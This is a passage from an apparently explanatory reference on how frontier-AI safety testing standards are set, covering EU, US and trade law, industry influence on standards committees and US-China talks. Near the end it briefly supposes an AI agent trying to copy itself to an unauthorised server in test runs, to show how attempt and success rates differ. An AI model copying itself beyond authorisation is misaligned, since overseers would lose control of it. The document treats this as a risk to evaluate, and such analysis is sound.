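The duties themselves have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and says some covered independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office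 can evaluate a model itself.

A developer that has never signed the Code could still have to explain who tested its model and how, because the duty comes from Article 55. Following the Code is only the most convenient way to meet that duty.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires some AI developers to explain their approach to standards. Its main provisions apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks".

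The word "approach" means that a developer can comply by explaining that it has read ISO/IEC 42001 and prefers its own system, or that it uses no outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the true answer may be that none were.

The same law also requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" the frameworks they publish. If a company writes that it will test every model by a named ISO/IEC method and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company can materially change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a coalition's method could become binding on a developer in California if the developer chooses to commit to it in its framework.

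New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", though it didn't require anyone to carry out the replication. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so a quotation from the June bill can't establish what the law requires now.

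California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill combined outside checks with the reasonable-care route, and it would have given the certifiers a great deal of power over which standards mattered.

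Legislators often rewrite a bill and keep its number. Anyone who relies on a summary of SB 813, or of Illinois' SB 315, needs to find out whether the bill became law and, if so, in which version. The main thing to check in an audit clause is whether the auditor examines the model or, as under the White House accord, only the company's controls. The clause should also make clear whether the company must fix what the auditor finds, and whether the regulator receives the full report or the company's summary of it.

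The FRONTIER Act is a federal proposal and binds nobody unless Congress enacts it. If Congress did pass a frontier AI law, readers would also need to check for a pre-emption clause, which could displace state requirements. Replacing a stronger state duty with a weaker federal one would reduce what developers are legally required to do.

### What trade law adds

World trade rules offer coalitions a different kind of influence. Where relevant international standards exist or are nearly complete, the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use them, "or the relevant parts of them, as a basis" for technical regulations. A regulation that follows such a standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

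The exceptions are wide. A government can depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its legitimate aim, for instance because of fundamental technological problems. With frontier models, a regulator could argue that a standard's test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. In a 2002 dispute over sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the complaining country has to show that the international standard would work. But Peru was able to show this and won its case against the EU.

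A standard agreed by a coalition may not count as an "international standard" under WTO rules. In a 2012 dispute about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a label definition agreed by a group of countries didn't qualify, because other countries could join the group only by invitation. Unless any WTO member can join NAAIMES on equal terms, its guide probably wouldn't qualify either, however good its method is. An ISO/IEC standard is much more likely to qualify, which is one reason for a coalition to accept the slow committee process.

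The agreement may also not apply, because it covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. WTO rules on standards for services are weaker. Even if the agreement applies, a regulation can't easily contradict a standard that contains no threshold. If SC 42 only tells evaluators to record the number of attempts, a government can set a limit of 2 successful attacks in 40 and still claim to have used the standard as its basis.

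### One test from the law to the evidence

The invented cyber test from the start of this reference can show who decides what under EU law. In that test, a tester posing as a low-skilled criminal asks a model to take control of 40 simulated company networks. Suppose the developer has signed the Code and wants to release the model in Europe.

| Step | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols | EU legislature, in Article 55 |
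| Risk | Cyber offence | The Code's drafters, with unnamed "international approaches" |
| Scenario | A low-skilled criminal attacks company networks | Developer |
| Method | One attempt at each of 40 networks | Developer and evaluator |
| Skill of the tester | At least that of the expected attacker | The Code |
| Logs and scoring rules | Full logs, exact versions, a stated way to combine attempts | NAAIMES guide, if the evaluator chooses to use it |
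| Threshold | Control of 15% of the networks | Developer |
| Checker | An independent laboratory | Qualifications from the Code, choice of laboratory by the developer |
| Access | 20 business days and a version with few safeguards | The Code, with room for argument |
| Evidence | A report to the AI Office with results, methods and sample runs | The Code |
| Consequence | No release until the risk is acceptable | Developer first, with the AI Office able to investigate |

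Only one row takes its content from an identifiable international text, and only because the evaluator chooses to use it. The evaluator would also be applying that guide to an agent test, which the guide doesn't cover. The planned ISO/IEC guidance on red teaming might later help with the method, but it wouldn't specify the 40 networks or the 15%.

The Code limits the developer's freedom to set the threshold by requiring a safety margin. A limit of 15% means 6 of the 40 networks. A model with a true success rate of exactly 15% would take over fewer than 6 about 43% of the time, so a developer that acted only at 6 would often miss the problem. If the developer acted at 4, the chance of missing it would drop to 13%. If the AI Office asked, the developer would have to justify choosing a margin of two networks rather than three, but no rule determines which margin is right.

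For each relevant evaluation, the developer has to provide all the results and at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. If the model took over 6 of the 40 networks, five random runs would include none of the successful attacks about 42% of the time, and an official who looked only at those five might conclude that the model was very bad at hacking. The developer must also hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

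If JTC 21 eventually writes a standard for this duty and the Commission cites it, the standard could specify the method and perhaps the minimum number of networks. A developer that used another method would then have to show that it was adequate. Until that happens, EU law requires an evaluation but does not require the international network's test. The Code describes what a good evaluation involves, and the developer can use the network's advice or ignore it.

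## Separating government influence from company influence

A country's delegation can introduce a testing clause that came from a company. Someone from the company may have sat in the delegation, or a public institute may have learned the method while testing the company's model. Researchers need to ask who had the idea, who worded the clause and who made it a requirement, because the answers often differ.

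### How the two get mixed up

Large developers send staff to many of the groups that write standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42, NIST's AI consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force among the groups the company takes part in. American experts work in SC 42 through a committee of INCITS, a standards developer that ANSI accredits, as INCITS's *Standards Activity for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* explains. If a company engineer persuades that committee to request a change to a draft, the request reaches SC 42 as an American comment, which other delegations could easily mistake for the US government's view.

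Public institutes also need companies' models to test. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). OpenAI works with both CAISI and UK AISI. Suppose an institute's software counts every timeout as a refusal, which makes a model look safer than it is, and a developer's engineer spots the mistake. A year later, the institute's guidance and the company's policy both include a check for timeouts, and each organisation could truthfully call the check its own practice.

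Agencies and companies also quote each other. Craig Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, prepared slides for an ANSI summit in July 2026 that quote IBM and Microsoft praising NIST's work. In one quote, IBM urges the US to keep using NIST's risk framework as "a means of influencing AI policy alignment between the United States and global allies". If an ally then adopts the framework, both the US government and IBM can claim some credit.

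Governments influence companies too. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told a panel in India that the company hadn't invested heavily in standards before, but that they had become a priority because regulation now referred to standards that didn't exist yet. A testing clause drafted by a Google employee may therefore exist only because a law created the need for it.

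### Records that help

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations in committee lists and acknowledgements | Who could have carried text from one place to another | Past jobs and consultants' clients |
| Funding disclosures | Whether a non-profit or university depends on developers | Free access to models, which is also worth money |
| Project proposals and first drafts | The content before the committee changed it | Earlier private drafts |
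| Earlier company policies | Whether companies already had a practice when governments asked for it | Private talks in which a government suggested it |
| Comment letters to agencies | What a company asked for, and when | Meetings and phone calls |

Dated documents from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, can help separate company influence from government influence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. One of its core tasks is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* gives the dates of its reports and its comments to US agencies.

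Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responds to NIST's plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It argues that testing under developers' frontier frameworks differs "in significant ways" from testing of narrow or less advanced AI. A researcher can compare NIST's outline, this letter and NIST's next draft. If the outline had one process for all AI and the next draft added a separate one for frontier models, the letter would be a plausible source of the change, but much less so if 30 other commenters had asked for the same thing.

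The letter may not be the Forum's only contribution. The Forum was a founding member of NIST's consortium, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists six consortium task groups, one of which is working on the same draft. Members could repeat their arguments in that group without leaving a public record.

NIST's zero drafts are still easier to trace than ISO's working drafts. The first zero draft, on documentation for AI datasets and models, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI (2026). Under its published process, NIST releases a concept paper, then a first draft, then further versions after comments, before submitting the text to a standards body. This lets outsiders see roughly when a change appeared. But NIST builds these drafts from what companies and others send in, so the ideas in a first draft may not be NIST's own.

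### INCITS project 594202x

ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write an American standard, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct risks they may pose to public safety and security, including new cyber and biological threats.

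ANSI didn't name the proposer, and the formal project notice doesn't seem to be available online. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and had already told the panel in India that best practices for frontier AI needed to "graduate into actual formal standards". But he could have been endorsing a project that someone else proposed, such as one of the Forum's members or somebody on the INCITS committee.

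On 16 June ANSI wrote that the work "will develop" a framework, but on 22 June ANSI (2026) called it "a newly approved framework". INCITS had almost certainly approved only the project, because ANSI was still looking for people to write the framework. No draft seems to be public as of early December 2026.

There is good evidence that companies shaped the starting point. ANSI's agenda for its July summit, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as "drawing on the risk management processes published by leading developers". However, ANSI isn't the committee writing the standard, and it doesn't link any particular policy to a clause. Meserole moderated the summit's discussion of the framework, with panellists from NIST, Microsoft and UC Berkeley, but NIST's part in the drafting is unknown.

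Capability thresholds are a good example of what to check when a draft appears. Speakers at the summit discussed using them, along with threat modelling, where empirical data doesn't exist yet, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). The idea has several possible sources:

| Date | Text | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a primer by METR | Two companies and a research organisation |
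| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies, at a summit of governments |
| February and June 2025 | Reports on thresholds | Frontier Model Forum |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the European Commission |

The first row comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If the American draft includes thresholds, governments at Seoul can't have been the original source, though they may have made a standards committee more willing to accept them. A more distinctive detail would be better evidence. For example, a draft that gave evaluators 20 business days with a model would point to the EU Code, unless an older company policy had the same figure.

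The draft would have a short route to SC 42, because the INCITS committee on AI also handles American participation there. The committee could ask ANSI to propose the framework as an ISO/IEC project, which would still need two-thirds of the votes and experts from five countries. When NIST starts an American standard of its own, NIST (2025) requires the project notice to state any intention to submit the text to ISO, IEC or their joint committee. INCITS presumably has to do the same under ANSI's rules, so its notice could show whether it intended to submit the text internationally. American experts could also suggest individual clauses for other SC 42 projects, but the origin of those clauses would be much harder to trace.

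The framework could matter even if it is used only in the United States. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, so a company could cite a standard based partly on its own policy.

### MLCommons and the Appia Foundation

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, contributes directly to ISO/IEC work and reports that Parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. If so, its influence on those examples is documented, but citing a benchmark as an example doesn't oblige anyone to use it. MLCommons also said both parts had reached the publication stage. ISO and IEC have published Part 2, but Part 3 was still on its second draft in 2026.

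MLCommons is also working on Part 8, the text-testing project that Singapore proposed. It has its own safety benchmark, AILuminate, and describes Part 8 as addressing what makes a benchmark useful. If Part 8 defined a good benchmark in a way that fit AILuminate, the definition could have come from MLCommons, or it could simply be a good one. The comment record would show whether Singapore's delegation, MLCommons or somebody else proposed it. MLCommons has a fair argument for taking part, because small firms can use open benchmarks without paying a competitor for a licence.

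The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, comes in after a standard is written. OpenAI says the foundation will write open specifications that turn international standards and other frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. This could give it a great deal of influence without any change to the standards themselves. For example, Part 8 as proposed sets no minimum number of prompts for a red team. If Appia told assessors to require 500, and customers accepted only assessments that followed Appia, 500 would become the minimum in practice without a vote by any national body.

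Of course, Appia could also choose 50. Anyone tracing a testing requirement therefore has to check the assessor's criteria as well as the standard.

### The planned standards authority

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning had not launched by 4 December 2026, as far as public records show. None of the companies seemed to have announced a launch, and the authority didn't appear to have a website.

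Reports about the proposed standards body differ partly because the plan changed. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. It would be able to slow the industry if needed, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

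Most of the other details are second-hand. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that the companies had wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The proposed authority would set standards for pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Stan notes that her outlet hadn't verified The Information's report and that nobody had defined the authority's enforcement powers.

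The comparison with FINRA is misleading if no government backs the new body. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A developer could presumably leave a purely private authority after failing a test. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July that design choices would determine whether a FINRA-style body for AI worked. Oversight was one of the biggest of those choices, and the companies now seem to be planning without it.

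### How many company experts take part?

There doesn't seem to be a public count of SC 42's experts by employer, or of OpenAI or Google staff across AI standards committees. The evidence is mostly lists of names and general statements, such as the finding that large multinationals account for most participation in European AI standards. Even with a full list, the count would depend on who is considered a company expert.

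The February panel in India shows the problem on a small scale. Apart from the moderator, it had eight speakers:

| Who counts as a company speaker | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Qualcomm, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Those four and the Frontier Model Forum | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Those five and MLCommons | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The other two speakers came from Singapore's government and India's national standards body. These shares describe a panel, so they aren't evidence about the membership of SC 42, which is a committee. A committee list would raise the same question about industry non-profits, and consultants would make that question harder to answer.

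Counting seats also ignores attendance. Suppose 8 of the 20 experts in a working group work for companies. Over ten meetings, each company expert attends nine and each of the others attends three. Companies then have 40% of the seats but 67% of the attendances. An expert can attend nine meetings without changing the text, so attendance doesn't measure influence either. Accepted comments would be a better measure if the committee published them and someone gave a rewritten threshold more weight than a punctuation fix.

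### Who should write the tests?

Developers have a strong case for a large role. They see their models months before anyone else, and they know which tests break, which ones a model has already seen in training and how much computing power it takes to run a test properly. A committee without that knowledge could write a test that is expensive and uninformative. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm told the panel in India that safety standards tend to lag behind products and that they need to be easy for engineering teams to apply. ANSI (2025) recommends that the private sector lead on AI standards, with government and other affected groups taking part.

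Companies can also move faster than governments. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on multilingual evaluations for weapons and cyber risks. That same month, NAAIMES completed a guide that included no practice for testing in different languages. The Forum had also published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. If governments waited for their own experts to catch up, the models would be on sale in the meantime.

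Critics reply that companies can choose tests they know their models will pass. Suppose a committee has ten equally good tests to choose from, and a model has a 50% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. If the committee picks at random, the model passes half the time. But if the developer has already run all ten in private, there is a 99.9% chance that its model passed at least one. The developer can then recommend that test and honestly defend it on its merits.

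A demanding test can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If testing a release costs $2 million, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion and 10% for one with $20 million. The large company can benefit from this difference even if it sincerely believes the test is necessary. A cheap test can also serve companies' interests by demanding too little of them, so cost alone doesn't show whether a committee has served its members' interests.

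Companies can also capture government bodies. A government institute that relies on a developer's goodwill to see models early has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer. Sending more officials to a committee therefore won't necessarily make its standards more independent of companies.

Rivalry between developers partly protects tests from company influence, because Anthropic has little reason to accept a test designed to suit OpenAI. It protects them less when all the developers want the same thing, such as the right to set their own thresholds. The large developers don't agree on everything, though: OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration, while Google and Meta didn't.

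Critics of company influence are right about the choice of tests and thresholds, where developers have the most to gain. Developers' help with methods is harder to do without. A sensible division would let developers propose and debug tests while somebody else chooses which tests count and what score is acceptable. Stan reports that Bill Gates has gone further and said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

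### Do the safeguards work?

Independent evaluators answer the criticism most directly, provided they can choose the tests. OpenAI writes that work by CAISI and UK AISI led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. This is some evidence that outside testing finds real problems. However, the statement comes from the company under test and doesn't show how often the institutes were overruled or denied access.

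After officials met the signatories in December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had also agreed under the White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor could therefore be hired a month before the standards it is supposed to use are in place. These dates make the promises easier to check, but they aren't evidence that the audits will work.

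ANSI requires the standards developers it accredits to balance voting on their committees, which is meant to stop one group from dominating. But sorting members into categories can miss financial ties between them. Suppose a 30-member committee has ten AI companies, ten customers and ten academics or public-interest members. If four of the customers resell the AI companies' models and three of the academics depend on grants from those companies, the committee would look balanced on paper, but 17 of its 30 members would have a financial interest in the companies' success.

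Requiring experts to act in a personal capacity may not help much. Baron and Kanevskaia's study of telecoms and internet committees found that working for a leading company helped people become chairs at the IETF, even though participants there act as individuals.

Published dissent would let outsiders see which objections a committee rejected and why. NIST's comment process partly allows this, since the civil-rights groups and the Princeton researchers could publish their objections to its benchmark draft. ISO and IEC offer no equivalent because their comment records are closed. Publishing dissent costs little compared with an audit, but it can't force a committee to listen. The discrimination tests that the civil-rights groups wanted didn't appear in the later NAAIMES guide.

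No study seems to have compared AI standards written with these safeguards to standards written without them. Researchers could start with one committee's drafts, record which changes companies and public bodies requested, and then run the resulting tests on models from companies that had no part in writing them. If models from the companies that helped write the official test did unusually well on it, but no better than other models on similar tests those companies hadn't seen, the critics would have much stronger evidence than they have now.

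## Choosing which governments to bring into a standards coalition

A government that wants a common test for frontier models has to decide whose agreement to seek first. It can start with its allies, try to get the United States and China into the same group, or take its proposal to a body that any country can join.

### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates these three options on responsiveness (how fast a group can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether the people and countries affected will trust it) and technical expertise.

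| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Open to all, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

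The case for allies is that a few like-minded countries can agree on standards quickly and revise them often, and their safety institutes already have staff who understand the models. But China may reject the standards, and so may the traditional standards bodies, which would lose their leading position. The paper predicts that other countries might copy the institutes' standards anyway, and suggests that the coalition could later submit them to SC 42.

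A coalition that includes both the United States and China could set a minimum level of safety for the companies that matter most. Both countries have plenty of people with experience in ISO, IEC and ITU. But they would probably negotiate in private, without industry, civil society or most other countries. China might also refuse to join a forum made up largely of American allies, so the paper allows for a version with only the United States and China.

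SC 42 has high legitimacy because its membership is broad and includes Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. It scores low on expertise because national standards bodies cover every industry and depend on domestic interests for advice about AI. The paper warns that this dependence could let industry capture them, and suggests safety institutes as their main advisers.

These ratings are judgements, and some don't fit the paper's text. Its table rates the allies' legitimacy as low, but its discussion says only that exclusivity "might slightly decrease" it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is also a strange example of a topic for SC 42, the slowest group with the least expertise, because the paper reports that NIST thought the subject needed more scientific groundwork before anyone standardised it. The discussion makes a better case for having SC 42 standardise vocabulary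 and the interfaces between systems, where broad adoption matters most.

### What Washington and Beijing want

According to NIST, CAISI takes part in NAAIMES to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims matter most for tests of what a model is willing to say. If a government that censors political speech helped write such a test, it might define a safe model as one that avoids politics. American values matter much less when calculating a margin of error, because the result doesn't depend on which country does the calculation.

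The Trump administration also sees national advantage as a form of safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On this view, a shared standard that slowed American developers could make the world less safe, even if its tests were good.

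China's government puts more emphasis on wide participation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body whose purposes include "beneficial, safe and fair" AI development, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A chair's statement from the concurrent conference called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and international crisis management. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which are probably the other signatories.

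The new organisation doesn't have a vote in SC 42, but its members may have one. Based on 2025 membership figures, 13 of the 29 could block a full standard if they were participating members of SC 42 and all voted against it. But signing the Shanghai agreement doesn't commit any of them to vote with China.

China has issued domestic rules on generative AI services, agents, human-like chatbots and the labeling of AI-generated content. It also has technical standards for safety tests, which are a much better guide than a conference statement to what its government wants a test to check.

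In SC 42, China has convened the group on computational approaches, not one on testing. ITU may suit Beijing better because its members are states. According to the 2024 paper, American critics have complained that ITU's procedures aren't rigorous enough to keep out politically motivated proposals, and some major US companies have left. Leaving makes it harder for those companies to stop such proposals. Chinese influence on frontier testing hasn't been shown in either body, and the comment records that might show it are closed.

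### What other governments want

The EU already has an AI law, so it wants standards that developers can use to comply with that law. It accepts international standards only if they fit EU values and fundamental rights. An international test that left out one of the law's duties would be of limited use to the EU, even if every other government supported it.

Middle powers such as Canada, Finland and Norway use many models that they can't inspect during development. The September call for mandatory testing before deployment and trusted evaluation in every region reflects this. Singapore has an additional interest because it is accrediting domestic testing firms, whose reports would presumably be worth more if foreign customers recognised the method.

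Several of these governments also meet the United States in smaller groups. Brookings and a European research centre run a forum on AI regulation and standards for officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The officials can compare positions there before a committee meets, but China and nearly all countries with few testing resources are absent.

The first problem for those countries is that models built elsewhere may work badly for them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that companies train models on data that underrepresents much of the world, and that these models then become the standard everyone else has to use. Poorer countries also have less computing power, fewer specialists and worse internet access. Only 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide.

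The African Union's 2024 AI strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. None of these is on the EU Code's fixed list of four risks.

African governments therefore have good reason to ask for a say in which risks the committee chooses, as well as a seat on it. Testing whether models can help make bioweapons is still useful to them, since a pandemic would spread beyond the country where it began. But if a water shortage caused by a data centre is more urgent, they may prefer to assign their scarce experts to that. Okolo and Raji also point out that rules designed for Europe may not suit countries with less capacity to enforce them.

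The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, compared the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI risks. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The comparison suggests that many governments couldn't yet use a demanding shared test on their own, although it relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements.

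### The meetings of 2026

| When and where | Who | Result relevant to testing |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| July, Geneva | UN member states | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| July, Shanghai | 29 founding countries | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Call for mandatory testing |
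| September, United States | The United States and China | First AI talks in their trade negotiations, then a planned channel for AI incidents |
| November, Paris | Governments, companies and others | Promise of a common evaluation framework |
| November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

Of these, only the UN dialogue is designed to be open to every state. In July, a UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Neither the dialogue nor the panel writes test standards, but both could influence which risks governments ask standards bodies to address.

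The US and Chinese governments were moving towards each other in private over the summer, although they publicly backed different groups. They had agreed in May to start talks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), and by September they were holding them. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) sums up another view of the summer.

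China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already met about AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. During Xi's state visit later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

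On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But the only specific result Bessent described concerned military decisions.

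A separate round of the US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a public account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether the officials met or exchanged any test methods. Three days before the scheduled date, the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described what developers must do before release as the next subject worth discussing.

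The discussion about testing is part of the trade negotiations, so it may stop if they break down. Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had recommended leaving export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the discussions. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyber threats and weapons misuse, with technical experts joining the senior officials.

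Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the September call or the Paris declaration, though either might still sign other shared texts. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and China signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States rejected. But the 2026 texts ask for outside testing. These two governments have the most to lose from intrusive tests of their leading developers, and so far they have preferred to discuss testing with each other.

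### How the 2024 ratings have held up

NAAIMES is the closest match to the paper's allied group, though their members differ. Kenya belongs to the network but didn't sign in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own. The network published its first guide 20 months after it was founded and five months after agreeing on the main points. Those five months support a high rating for responsiveness once members know what they want to write, though the first 15 months look less responsive.

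The paper was too optimistic about how much allies would agree on. It recommended setting safety thresholds with allies, but the guide contains none. It also assumed that allies had similar aims, but in September Canada backed mandatory testing while the United States, Britain and France stayed out. A small group can work quickly either because its members agree or because they have left out the points they disagree on.

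The prediction about the United States and China was better. The paper identified incident response as a suitable subject for them, and two years later they agreed to build a channel for reporting incidents. Its timing was wrong, with progress hoped for around the French summit of February 2025. It also described safety institutes as the negotiators, but Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks. Whether the "high" rating for expertise proves accurate will depend on the two sides bringing people who know how to test a model.

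SC 42 grew from 39 participating members in August 2024 to 49 in 2025. Its project on testing text-based generative AI may not be published until 2028, so the low rating for responsiveness still seems fair. The low rating for expertise is harder to defend, because more than 800 experts take part in the committee's work. Many of them probably work for companies, so the committee may mainly lack independent expertise.

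Different groups can handle different parts of a requirement, and the paper recommends using all three. I'd start with allies for a new test method, to find out whether it works before 49 countries debate it. The US and China can set up an emergency contact without waiting for those results. SC 42 is the best place for a method that governments want to cite in trade rules, since the WTO may not recognize a text written by an invited group as an international standard.

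### Loss of control in a Chinese and a European text

American and Chinese leaders already use similar language about controlling AI. Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and Bessent talks about keeping human judgement "in command". Neither phrase specifies what to test, so the World Internet Conference report and the EU Code are more useful to compare.

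| | World Internet Conference report, November 2026 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Loss of control over highly autonomous systems, grouped with deception and self-replication | Loss of control, one of four risks every signatory must assess |
| Models covered | Defined by capability, with no fixed compute figure | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Method | Dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment | Evaluations that bring out the model's abilities and test its safeguards |
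| Threshold | Set in advance, with no figure given | Risk tiers that the developer defines and justifies |
| If the risk is too high | Stronger safeguards, restricted use or a postponed release | No release until the developer has reduced the risk |
| Legal position | Advice that represents no country | A voluntary way to meet a legal duty |

Both texts treat loss of control as something to investigate before release, and both call for setting thresholds before anyone sees the results. An evaluator who had prepared for one would therefore have done much of the preparation for the other.

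The Chinese-led report resembles the European approach, but the two weren't developed independently. The programme behind the report has a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, and its listed contributors include people from BSI and SaferAI, a European research group. The report also cites the Seoul commitments and the International AI Safety Report. These shared researchers and sources could explain most of the resemblance. The resemblance also isn't evidence that Beijing has accepted the European approach, because the report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position.

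The agreement does not extend to what counts as losing control. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that China and the United States first had to settle which model behaviour was a serious loss of control. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an unauthorised server in 30 of 200 test runs and succeeds in 6. An institute that counts attempts reports 15%, and one that counts successes reports 3%. If the institutes were in different countries that had agreed on a 5% limit, the same model would fail in one country and pass in the other.

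### A refusal test with different forbidden questions

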